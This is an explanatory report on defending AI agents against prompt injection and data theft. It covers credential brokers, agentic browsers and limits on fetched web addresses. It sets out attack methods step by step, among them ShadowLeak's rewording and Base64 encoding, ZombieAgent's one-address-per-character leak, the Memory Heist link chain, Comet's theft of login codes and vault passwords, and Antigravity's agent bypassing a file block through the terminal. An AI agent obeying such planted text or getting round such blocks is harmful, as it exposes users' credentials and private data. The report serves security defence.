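1. The developer gives the agent a placeholder instead of the mail token. In Hartman's design this is a session token that only the broker accepts.
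2. The agent asks to read the latest messages. Its request goes to the broker, because the network blocks direct connections to the mail provider or directs the provider's address to the broker.
3. The broker checks which agent sent the request and whether that agent may perform this action at this destination. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending the placeholder to some other server, the attacker gets a string that the mail provider won't accept.
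4. The broker takes the real token from its vault, adds it to the request and forwards the request to the mail provider.
5. The provider returns the messages through the broker. The application adds them to the context, including the one with the diagnosis.

The second step has to hold even when an attacker controls the agent. Hartman warns against relying on the agent to use the broker voluntarily, since a compromised agent will try to contact the service directly. He also wants the agent to have no network connection to the vault and no permission to read the vault's files.

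Hartman splits the broker into two parts. The first decides whether to allow a request and never handles keys. The second handles the keys and acts only on signed decisions from the first. An attacker who takes over the first part can approve requests but can't copy the keys. Of the eleven threats Hartman lists, he rates only the compromise of the second part as critical. The Drift theft shows how much an attacker can gain from a single store of keys.

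### A proxy or a short-lived token

Hartman compares the proxy with two other designs. In one, the broker uses the long-lived key to obtain a temporary token with narrow permissions and gives the agent that token. In the other, the broker gives the agent the long-lived key itself and schedules the key to be revoked.

| | Proxy | Short-lived token | Long-lived key, revoked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
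| What the agent holds | A placeholder | A real token, for seconds or minutes | The real key, until revocation |
| If a thief copies it | The service rejects it | The thief can use it until it expires | The thief can use it until revocation succeeds |
| Services it works with | Any | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| Main cost | Every request takes a detour, and a broker failure stops all of them | The broker no longer sees the requests | If revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely |

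Hartman recommends the short-lived token wherever the service supports it. He would use the proxy mainly for services that don't, and the long-lived key only as a last resort. The proxy gives the strongest isolation, but it adds delay and has to parse the requests and responses of every service behind it.

Hartman uses "agent" to mean both the model and the program around it. A short-lived token can therefore be in the program's memory without entering the model's context. This distinction matters less if the agent has a shell, because the model may be able to use the shell to read the token from a file or from memory and print it into the context.

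Short token lifetimes help most against thieves who work slowly. If an outbound gate forced an attacker to extract a 40-character token by having the agent open one page per character, the agent would need 40 page visits. A 60-second lifetime would allow 1.5 seconds for each and leave no time to use the token afterwards. But if the agent can write the whole token into one web address, the attacker may need only a few seconds. The thief at Cloudflare copied the support cases in less than three and a half minutes, so a token valid for five minutes would have lasted long enough for the final export, but not for the days of preparation before it.

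Hartman adds a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) to make a copied token useless on its own, even before it expires. The agent's program creates a private key, and the service accepts the token only with a signature made by that key. The token and the key are on the same machine, and Hartman acknowledges that a thief who copies both defeats the protection.

These measures are designed to prevent someone from using a stolen token on another machine. They don't help if the attacker misuses the agent on its own machine. A tricked agent connects from the correct network address, and its program signs each request with the correct key. Okta's address restriction would have accepted those requests too.

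The proxy can help protect private data because all responses pass through it. A developer could have it remove parts of a response, such as the bodies of messages, before the response reaches the agent. The short-lived tokens that Hartman recommends don't allow this, because the agent contacts the service directly and the response doesn't pass through the broker.

### What an injected agent can do through a broker

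If the attacker's text tells the agent to search the mailbox for medical letters, the broker receives a correctly formed request from a known agent for a permitted action. It adds the real token and forwards the request.

Hartman anticipates part of this problem. His agents must submit a reason with each request, but the broker only records it for later investigation and is not allowed to use it when deciding. This is sensible, since an agent hijacked by prompt injection could write a convincing reason. The broker instead bases its decision on the agent's identity, the requested service and action, and the agent's usual behaviour, and it passes riskier requests to a person. These checks might catch an agent that suddenly exports thousands of records, as the thief did in the Drift case, but one more mailbox search would look like the agent's normal activity.

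The broker can also leak the key if its rules for destinations are too loose. Suppose it adds the key to any request for an address that ends in the provider's domain, and the provider lets customers publish their own pages under that domain. An attacker can publish such a page and trick the agent into opening it, and the broker will send the attacker the real key. The same can happen if the broker follows a redirect to another site and sends the key along. A rule should therefore name the exact host, and preferably the permitted operations, and the broker should check the destination again after every redirect.

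A legitimate service can return the key too. Some debugging pages display the entire request, and an error message may quote the rejected key. The key then enters the context in the fifth step, as part of the response. A proxy can search responses for the exact key and remove it, but this fails if the service returns the key encoded. It also fails if the agent is allowed to create new keys, because an attacker could have the agent request one, and the service would return a valid key that the broker does not have.

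The agent may also find credentials that the broker doesn't manage. Hartman lists environment variables, configuration files and the memory of other programs as places to look, and he considers shared development machines especially hard to secure. The places the LiteLLM malware searched suggest what an agent with a shell could find on such a machine. Installing a broker without removing the old copies of the keys therefore achieves little.

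Narrower permissions, usually called scopes, reduce the damage in most of these cases. In Hartman's example, a broker might let an agent read and write everywhere in Slack, a workplace chat service, or only write to one channel. A mail token can be limited to reading, or to one folder, only if the mail provider supports it. If the provider offers only full mailbox access, even a short-lived token grants full access, and to restrict it the developer would need a proxy that understands requests to the provider well enough to refuse some of them. Hartman also warns that an attacker who controls several agents can combine scopes that each look harmless alone.

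Scopes also can't exclude what the task requires, which here includes opening the hospital's email.

### The mailbox behind a broker

Suppose the developer follows Hartman's advice as far as the mail provider allows. The agent gets a read-only token that expires after 60 seconds and works only with its program's signature. At 9:00 it opens the hospital's email and tells the user about the diagnosis, and by 9:01 the token has expired.

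In the afternoon the agent follows the planted instructions on the web page and writes the diagnosis into a web address. Requesting that address requires no credential, so the request need not go through the broker. None of Hartman's eleven threats covers private data that a service has properly returned to the agent.

The developer could also send all web requests through the broker and have it refuse some, but the broker would then be an outbound gate.

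The mailbox probably contains other credentials, such as login codes and links for resetting passwords. A broker that protects the mail token still delivers these to the agent in ordinary messages, much as the Drift token gave access to support cases containing API tokens. A proxy could help by filtering messages before they reach the agent. Cloudflare searched its stolen cases for its own tokens with software that recognised their typical patterns and unusually random characters, and the proxy could do the same. Filtering out the diagnosis would be much harder, because it is made of ordinary words and the user has asked the agent to read it.

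## Attacks on agents in logged-in browsers

A browser does much of what a credential broker does. When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a string that identifies the logged-in user, and the browser sends that cookie with later requests to the site. An agent that works inside the browser doesn't need to see the cookie or the password. When it opens the user's webmail, the browser sends the cookie and the user's mail appears on the page.

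This makes a logged-in browser the hardest place to use a credential gate. A developer can sometimes limit a mail token to reading or to one folder, but a login session usually lets the agent do whatever the user can do on that site, including sending messages and changing settings. People also stay logged in to many sites, so an agent asked to summarise a web page may also be able to access the user's bank account and employer's files.

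### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. A page's origin consists of its scheme (http or https), host name and port number. A script on a page from one origin can't read data from a page of another origin, so a malicious site in one tab can't read a bank statement open in another. All three parts must match exactly, so the http and https versions of the same page count as different origins (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*).

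The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user may copy a paragraph from an email and paste it into any site, because the user knowingly chose to transfer it. An agent can move text between sites too, but an attacker can direct it by planting instructions on a page. For example, an agent may read a private page and keep the contents in its context, then later open the attacker's page, follow the instructions there and type the private text into a form. No script has read anything from another origin, so the policy doesn't block the transfer.

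Data can cross between sites even without an attacker. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a page displays another site's page inside a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise what is on screen and put the summary in a text box. If the agent includes the frame's contents, the outer site receives text that its own scripts could not have read. The researchers tested five agentic browsers and six language models, mostly on artificial pages, and found such leaks both with and without planted instructions. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents.

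Wang and colleagues built a version of this, called SOPGuard, into an open-source browser. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and applies the same labels to anything the agent writes based on it. If the agent tries to write labelled text into a page from another origin, the browser stops and asks the user. On the researchers' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero and increased running time by 2 to 6%.

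That result depends on the user refusing the transfers that an attacker wants. In the mailbox example, the rule also fails if planted text gets the agent to email the diagnosis to a stranger from the user's own webmail. The agent then reads and writes on a single origin, so a check that compares origins doesn't flag the transfer.

### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They made simple web pages, placed some in frames from another origin, and asked each agent what it could read and do. Every agent had the logged-in user's view of pages, although OpenAI's Atlas had it only in its logged-in state. The agents differed in most other respects.

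| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads a password shown as dots | Followed a simple instruction on a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
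| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An agent that can read across origins and type into pages can steal data if an attacker injects instructions. Four of the seven agents could do both. Edge's agent could not read frames or type, but it was the only one that read several tabs from different origins without asking for permission.

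Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out two complete thefts on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one, the outer page stole the contents of a frame. This is harder to do to a real bank, because many sites refuse to appear inside another site's page, and browsers may withhold the cookies that would log the user in there. In the other, the frame stole the contents of the page around it. That seems the more realistic danger, since websites routinely show other companies' advertisements in frames.

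The other three agents that met the conditions refused the simple planted instruction. The researchers did not try to write a better one, so the refusals are little evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The tests do show that in these browsers, the same-origin policy protects the user against the agent only as well as the model resists prompt injection, even though the policy itself holds whether or not anyone has tricked the model. Vendors update these products often, so individual entries in the table may be out of date.

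An agent may still have access to a page's contents after the user closes the tab. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional user named Alice liked, and it listed animals from pages they had visited earlier. An attacker could also use this memory to plant false information. In the researchers' example, a phishing page gives a false telephone number for the user's bank, and the agent may repeat it when the user later asks for the number.

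Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack, and Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

### Login codes, reset links and download links

The login codes and reset links in a mailbox are private data that also work as credentials. Many websites email a code or link to anyone who tries to log in or has forgotten a password, and whoever has it can enter the account.

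Brave's researchers used such a code in an attack on Comet in the summer of 2025. Brave makes a browser with its own AI assistant, so it competes with Perplexity. In the demonstration by Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, a user asks Comet to summarise a discussion on Reddit, where an attacker has hidden instructions in a comment. Comet then does the following:

1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
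2. It starts a login with that address, and Perplexity emails a one-time code.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker can read them.

The attacker can now log in to the user's Perplexity account, even though Comet never had the password to that account or to the user's email. Deleting old codes from the mailbox would not have helped, because the attack caused Perplexity to send a new one.

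Perplexity issued a first fix two days after Brave reported the problem on 25 July, but Brave found it incomplete. A later test suggested that the attack no longer worked, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then found that the problem was still not fully fixed. According to SQ Magazine's *Comet Browser Security Flaw Exposed User Data*, Perplexity told CNET that it had patched the flaw.

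Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser extension of that name. The user asks Claude to summarise recent emails, and one of them contains hidden instructions that get Claude to run the attacker's script in the browser. The script copies the inbox and continuously monitors it for new messages. The attacker meanwhile starts logins or password resets on other sites and receives each code as it arrives. Login codes typically expire within minutes, but the monitoring gets them to the attacker in time. Zenity, a security firm, took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude itself in this way.

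The same attack shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker's account. Google Drive treats this as ordinary sharing, so an attacker who controls the session for only a few minutes can keep access to the files even after the user changes the password or logs out everywhere.

Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as "informative" in January 2026 and declared the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the flaws remain unpatched.

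Cloud storage services can also create pre-authenticated download links, which need no login. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, can retrieve such links to files its user can access. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how an attacker could make the agent put data in a message to its user. The agent sends this message without asking for approval, and the data could leak when the user opens it.

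These download links weaken any defence that limits how much text can leave. An attacker would need a great many requests to copy out a 200-page contract through a channel that carries little text per request. With a download link, the attacker only needs to get the link out, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the file.

A developer who lets an agent read all incoming mail therefore in effect gives it a way into any account that sends codes to that mailbox. Users can reduce the danger by getting codes from an app on their phone instead, provided the site doesn't also let people recover the account by email.

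### An unlocked password vault

A password manager keeps a user's passwords in one encrypted vault and fills them in on the right websites. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password so that users of its Comet browser could log in to sites more smoothly while the agent worked. Zenity Labs tested the combination, and its *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation was enough for an attacker to take everything in the vault.

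The vulnerability depended on two default settings. Once the user had unlocked 1Password's browser extension, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours. During that time, it automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website, where the user can view the whole vault.

The attacker's invitation showed ordinary meeting details at the top and had instructions much further down, where the user was unlikely to scroll. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, it opened the user's 1Password vault, searched for a login, made the password visible and read it. It then sent the username and password to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them, and told the user that the meeting was taken care of. In a second version, Comet changed the password to the 1Password account and sent the attacker the recovery details needed to take it over. Zenity notes that requiring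 a second login factor would have prevented this takeover. A second factor would not have stopped Comet from reading passwords in a vault that was already open.

Zenity reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password's response, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), says that the attack did not bypass any of the product's security controls. For example, the extension still filled in passwords only on sites that matched the saved address. That is correct, but that check was irrelevant to this attack because Comet read the password on 1Password's own website, where it was displayed to the signed-in user.

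1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in, but left automatic sign-in on by default. Zenity says users can also set the extension to prompt them before it fills in a password. In February 2026, Perplexity improved Comet's detection of injections, made it require confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from specific sites. Zenity considers site blocking the strongest of Perplexity's changes and says that blocking Comet from 1Password's site would have prevented the entire attack, but users have to set up the block for each site.

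### A game that ends in a code repository

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (June 2026) describes a test by the security firm LayerX of whether a game could make agents ignore their training. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, such as 5 for the sum of 2 and 2. Once the agent has learned to follow the game's rules, the game sends it to an address that redirects to a private GitHub repository where the user is logged in, with instructions to copy the text it finds there. In the test, that text was a file containing login details.

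LayerX tried this on five browsers (Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and on Anthropic's Chrome extension. All six copied the details and sent them to the attacker. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts each one needed, so the result can't be compared with the success rates from larger tests.

LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It lists OpenAI's product as fixed and says Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report, and the makers of the other three browsers did not respond.

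A model that refuses to copy a password from a repository may well do it as part of a game, so LayerX recommends a check outside the model's reasoning, in which the browser asks the user before the agent reads anything behind a login. In this test, the user would have learned that the agent was about to open the employer's code as part of a game.

### What each gate leaves readable

Users and developers can still restrict an agent in a logged-in browser in several ways. The table assumes that each works as intended.

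| Gate | What it withholds from the agent | What the agent can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | All of the user's sessions | Public pages, and anything private already in its context |
| Permission for each site | Sites the user has not approved | Everything the user's account shows on an approved site |
| The user types the password | The password, if the agent can't read the field | Everything the account shows after login |
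| A password manager fills the field | The password and any login code it fills in | Everything the account shows after login |
| A hard block on a site | Everything on that site | Copies of the site's data elsewhere, for example in email |

Logged-out browsing takes the most authority away from the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the agent in Atlas's logged-out Agent Mode couldn't open pages as the user until they switched it to the logged-in state. The setting persists, so someone who logs the agent in for one task may leave it logged in for the next. In *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts for its own extension, which has a similar effect. Either measure would suit the web summary in the mailbox example, but the agent can't check the mailbox without logging in.

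Per-site permissions can let an agent into a user's mailbox while keeping it out of their bank, but this protection depends on how sites are added. In one mode of Claude in Chrome, Claude proposes a plan that lists the sites it would use, and the user approves it. Zenity's hidden instructions got Claude to add Google Drive to the plan, which a user who had asked for help with email could easily find reasonable. The tool that ran the attacker's code needed no site approval. Anthropic also lets an organisation's administrators set an allowlist of sites, which Claude can't expand by proposing a plan.

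If the user types the password, it stays out of the conversation, but the agent may still read it from the page. In the University of Washington tests, two of the agents read a password that the screen showed only as dots. To keep the password private, the user has to be sure that the agent stops looking at the page until the login is complete.

1Password has built that pause into an integration for Claude. The agent asks to log in, and the user approves the request in 1Password's desktop app. The agent then stops reading the page while the extension fills in the password, submits the form and checks whether it worked. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before the agent resumes. The agent learns the username and whether the login succeeded, but not the password. The extension can also fill in one-time codes stored in 1Password, so they don't have to pass through the mailbox. It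 does not yet support passkeys, a newer kind of login that replaces passwords.

This arrangement is much better than the open vault that Zenity exploited, although 1Password's account describes the design and gives no test results. 1Password says its guarantees no longer apply once the agent is logged in, and that the agent's behaviour then depends on the agent product's safeguards.

Suppose the hospital posts the diagnosis on a patient website and only emails a notice that there is news. 1Password could log the agent in without revealing the password to it. The agent would then open the results page and take a screenshot. Anthropic confirms that whatever is visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation, so the diagnosis would still enter the agent's context, as it did when it came by email.

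A hard block would prevent this if it covered the patient website. Ordinary code enforces such a block, so planted text can't override it, but the block has to cover every route to the data. A default setting in Google's code editor Antigravity barred its agent from reading files that programmers exclude from their shared code, which often include the one with their passwords and keys. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack from November 2025 in which a web page contained instructions, in tiny print, to collect such keys. The setting kept the agent's file reader from opening the file but did not apply to terminal commands, so the agent used the terminal to print the file's contents. In the reasoning trace that Willison quotes, the agent notes that a command might work "as it operates at the shell level".

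The agent used its browser to send the keys to a site on Antigravity's default allowlist. PromptArmor did not report the attack to Google, because Antigravity already warned new users about the risk of data theft. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another way to steal data from Antigravity, which also relied on the agent's ability to read secrets through the terminal.

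Perplexity had a similar problem when it blocked Comet from opening files on the user's computer. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that Zenity bypassed the block twice by writing the file's address in a different form. Atlas could not click Amazon's final purchase button itself, so it asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

Blocking an agent from a whole website is easier to get right than blocking it from a file or a button, because there are fewer ways to reach a whole website. But the block protects only the information on that site, not copies elsewhere. If a hospital posts a diagnosis on its site and also emails it to the user, the user would have to block the agent from the mailbox too, and the agent could no longer check the mail.

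## Attacks on limits to the web addresses an agent may open

Once an agent has read the diagnosis, keeping that information private means limiting what the agent can send. Opening a web page is one of the easiest ways for an agent to send something.

When an agent opens a web address, the site's server receives the full address and usually logs it. An attacker who owns the site can set up the server to return an ordinary-looking page for any address, including one that ends in somebody's diagnosis, and then read the diagnosis in the log. OpenAI notes that such a request can happen in the background, for example when ChatGPT previews a link, so the user may never notice it.

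Restricting the agent to reading doesn't solve this. Claude's fetch tool can't submit data to a site, but *The Read-Only Lie* points out that its requests still carry an address. The AI company also can't delete the data afterwards. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* warns that website publishers may keep whatever the address contained, even for customers whose data Anthropic does not retain.

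Vendors have limited which addresses an agent may open. They have tightened these limits over time, often after researchers found a way around the previous ones.

### Any address

*Takedown* (2025), a paper on attacks against coding agents, compared the agents' fetch tools and found one that opened any address without asking the user. That agent's context included details of the user's system and the contents of open files, so an attacker could make the agent send them out. The paper also found ways to make the agent read the computer's other files, so an attacker could obtain those too.

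In 2025, the security firm Radware carried out ShadowLeak, a well-documented attack on ChatGPT's deep research mode, which has this freedom. In this mode, ChatGPT spends 5 to 30 minutes collecting material for a report and can search the user's Gmail as well as the web. The attacker's email, the message about restructuring that OpenAI later reproduced, contained instructions to find an employee's name and home address in another email and to open a web address that included both.

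Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the researchers got there:

1. They asked for the data directly, and then disguised the request as the user's own. The agent refused both times.
2. They noticed that the agent searched the web for a suspicious address instead of opening it. By asking the agent about its tools, they learned the name of the one that opens pages.
3. They named that tool in the email and told the agent to retry after a failure. Some requests now went through, but often without the employee's details.
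4. They told the agent to convert the details to Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and presented this as a security measure. The agent then sent them.

Radware says the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that the email it reproduced worked about half the time. The two companies may have tested different versions. Either way, the model's refusals were a poor substitute for a limit in code, because Radware could keep rewording the email until the agent complied. The Base64 step would also have defeated a filter that searched outgoing addresses for the employee's name.

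The request left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its staff's computers and filtered its office network would not have seen it. Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August, and Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

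In the mailbox example, an agent that may open any address can leak the diagnosis, the user's name and the name of the hospital in one request. A limit on address length would hardly help, because all three facts would fit in far fewer than the 250 characters that Anthropic's fetch tool allows.

### Only addresses given to the agent

After the ShadowLeak attack, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them. ChatGPT refused to add anything to an address, even when explicitly told to. This blocked ShadowLeak, which relied on the agent writing the stolen details into the address.

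Radware got around the new rule by supplying the addresses in advance. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that lists one address for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. The agent finds the private text, converts it to lower case and opens the matching address for each character in turn. To preserve the order, the attacker can supply a separate set of addresses for each position, which takes 360 addresses for a string of ten letters or digits.

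By Radware's account, ChatGPT added nothing to any address in this attack, so a stricter ban on additions would have made no difference. The attacker only needed the agent to choose among addresses, and the leakage formula applies to any such choice. The press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* instead attributes the flaw to OpenAI's failure to restrict the addition of a single letter to an address.

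Radware reported this attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. According to SecurityBrief's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026), which covered the disclosure on 8 January, ChatGPT will now open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has entered it in the chat.

Radware also found a way to repeat the leak in later conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, and from opening an attacker's addresses stored in memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory before using Gmail. Radware shared a file that wrote two rules into memory: read the attacker's email and follow its instructions whenever the user sends a message, and save any sensitive information the user shares. The addresses came from the email,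 so the ban on opening addresses from memory didn't apply.

In another demonstration, Radware changed the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Limiting the web addresses an agent may open can't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to receive any data.

In the mailbox example, the attacker could list one address for each of several hundred medical conditions. The agent would then reveal the diagnosis with a single request, instead of one request per letter.

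### Claude's fetch tool and The Memory Heist

Code outside the model enforces a similar rule for Claude's fetch tool. In the developer version, the tool can open an address only if the address has already appeared in a message from the user, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch result, so it cannot open one that Claude has composed.

Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, thought the ban on composed addresses did the most to prevent theft, because most such attacks have the model write private data into an address. He also saw a weakness, because developers often paste strangers' text into what the tool treats as the user's message, and their own tools may return such text too. In the mailbox example, if the developer's mail tool passes emails to Claude, every link in every email becomes a permitted address. An attacker could then send the list of web addresses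 by email, as Radware did.

In *The Memory Heist*, published on 9 July 2026, Ayush Paul describes how he stole data using the web-fetching tool in the consumer version of Claude. The tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, and an attacker can put any links on his own page. Ten months earlier, Willison had concluded that nobody could use the tool to steal data, after it refused to open an address that Claude had composed. Anthropic's developer documentation already listed links on fetched pages as permitted at the time.

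The attack, as Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, and *The Read-Only Lie* describe it, worked like this:

1. Claude opened the website of a coffee shop that Paul had made up.
2. The server recognised Claude by the identifying text that its requests include, and sent it a page that ordinary visitors didn't see.
3. The page claimed that an AI assistant had to identify its user before it could enter, and offered a link for each letter of the alphabet.
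4. Claude opened the link for the first letter of the user's name. The next page offered links for the second letter, and so on.
5. Paul could read the name from the addresses that Claude had requested. He got the user's employer and home town in the same way.

Claude took these details from its memory of past conversations, so starting a new chat before visiting the website would not have protected the user.

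Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* reproduces an attack that uses nested links, in which each address contains all the letters chosen so far. The last request alone therefore reveals the whole word, even if the earlier requests arrive out of order or not at all. A ban on opening the same address twice wouldn't help, because no address repeats. The attacker doesn't have to prepare a page for each of the roughly 309 million possible six-letter strings, since the server can create pages as the agent requests them.

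Tencent's researchers stored an API key in their test agent's memory and showed it pages with 37 links, one for each letter, each digit and a hyphen. The agent spelled out the key through these links at one character every one to two seconds.

The researchers had told their agent to follow any instructions it found on web pages. Their test therefore shows that the links can carry a key, but it does not measure how often a commercial agent would follow malicious instructions.

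Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude by no longer letting the tool follow links on pages it has fetched. Willison reports that Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the flaw itself. The fix makes Claude less useful for reading anything spread over several linked pages, such as a manual. In the mailbox example, the page with the planted paragraph can no longer supply the links. An attacker could presumably still use his own pages if they turn up in Claude's search results, but he would have to get them into the search index beforehand.

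Developers who build their own agents may not have this protection. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still listed addresses from earlier fetch results as permitted. On the same page, Anthropic warns developers not to use the tool where Claude handles both sensitive data and untrusted text. For developers worried about leaks, it suggests turning the tool off, limiting the number of fetches or allowing only certain sites.

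There is no default limit on the number of fetches, and even a limit of one would not protect the diagnosis from an attacker who offers a different link for each medical condition.

A list of allowed sites is stronger, provided the code compares names correctly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could fetch pages from certain trusted sites without asking the user. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* explains that versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address started with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a longer name that began the same way, and Claude Code would have sent requests there automatically. Anthropic's documentation also warns of names that look identical to a trusted name but contain a letter from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "a", and belong to somebody else.

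### Only addresses a crawler has found in public

In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter check in a blog post and in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. A crawler, a program that collects web pages as a search engine does, records addresses it finds in public. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open an address on its own, the application checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT opens the address. Otherwise, the application tells ChatGPT to try another site or shows the user a warning.

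OpenAI reasons that a web address that already exists independently of a conversation is much less likely to contain private data from that conversation. It considered allowing the agent to open only well-known sites, but found this insufficient because such sites can redirect the agent elsewhere. It also worried that frequent warnings would teach people to click through them.

The check would have blocked ShadowLeak, because no crawler would have already found an address containing that employee's encoded details. It would also have blocked the nested links in The Memory Heist, unless the crawler had happened to follow the same path. With the check in place, the attacker can no longer create pages while the theft is in progress.

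But an attacker can publish the addresses in advance. In 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, described a trick that uses one address per letter. He says it still works if all the addresses are in OpenAI's index, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the gap. OpenAI's reasoning applies to each address separately and doesn't cover which ones the agent chooses to open.

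A medical website might have a separate page for each condition, and a crawler would have found those pages long ago. An attacker who ran such a site could use planted text to ask the agent to look up the user's condition there. The agent would open one ordinary public page, and the attacker could learn the condition from the site's log.

The log wouldn't show whose condition it was, because the request comes from OpenAI's servers. If the planted text is on a public web page, the attacker learns only that somebody who visited it has the condition, and he would need further requests to find out who. But if he emails the text to one person and refers to pages he uses for nobody else, he already knows whose condition it is. So the check probably makes it harder to steal from strangers in bulk than from a chosen victim.

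Rehberger suggests storing a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a repeated request doesn't reach the site again. This would have much the same effect as banning repeat visits, and wouldn't protect a diagnosis that can be leaked in a single request.

He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features. OpenAI first added an address check in December 2023, and he later found that its macOS and iOS apps lacked it. Radware found a similar omission when it developed ShadowLeak. OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the tool that deep research used to open pages.

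### Only cached pages

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes further by letting the agent read only stored copies of web pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the network that OpenAI controls. A site's owner therefore learns nothing when the agent opens pages, regardless of which addresses it opens or how many. ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and The Memory Heist all depended on a server receiving the agent's requests.

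A cache protects the diagnosis only if OpenAI decides which pages to copy, and when, independently of agents' requests. If OpenAI fetched a missing page because an agent asked for it, the site's owner would learn of that request. Claude's fetch tool also has a cache for speed, but Claude can still request pages from the live web.

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The table shows what the mode changes, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

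| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only; search results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still works |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user can't give it access to the network |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but the user can upload them |
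| Connected apps, personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access to outside services and no write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, workspaces with an administrator | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

Users therefore lose most of ChatGPT's agent features. It can't carry out tasks on live websites or write a deep research report, and its shopping and personal finance features don't work. It may also be unable to summarize this morning's news if the cache has no copy yet. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode, and recommends it for those who handle sensitive data and want stricter protection.

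Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design because it uses fixed rules to cut off the route to the attacker, without asking a language model to judge each request. He infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI says that even with the mode on, data could still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Neither its announcement nor its help page gives test results.

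Memory stays on in Lockdown Mode, so ChatGPT may save a diagnosis from a protected chat. If the user turns Lockdown Mode off for another chat, perhaps to read a page that isn't in the cache, the saved diagnosis may be in the context while the agent has access to the live web. Paul's attack on Claude took its data from memory in this way.

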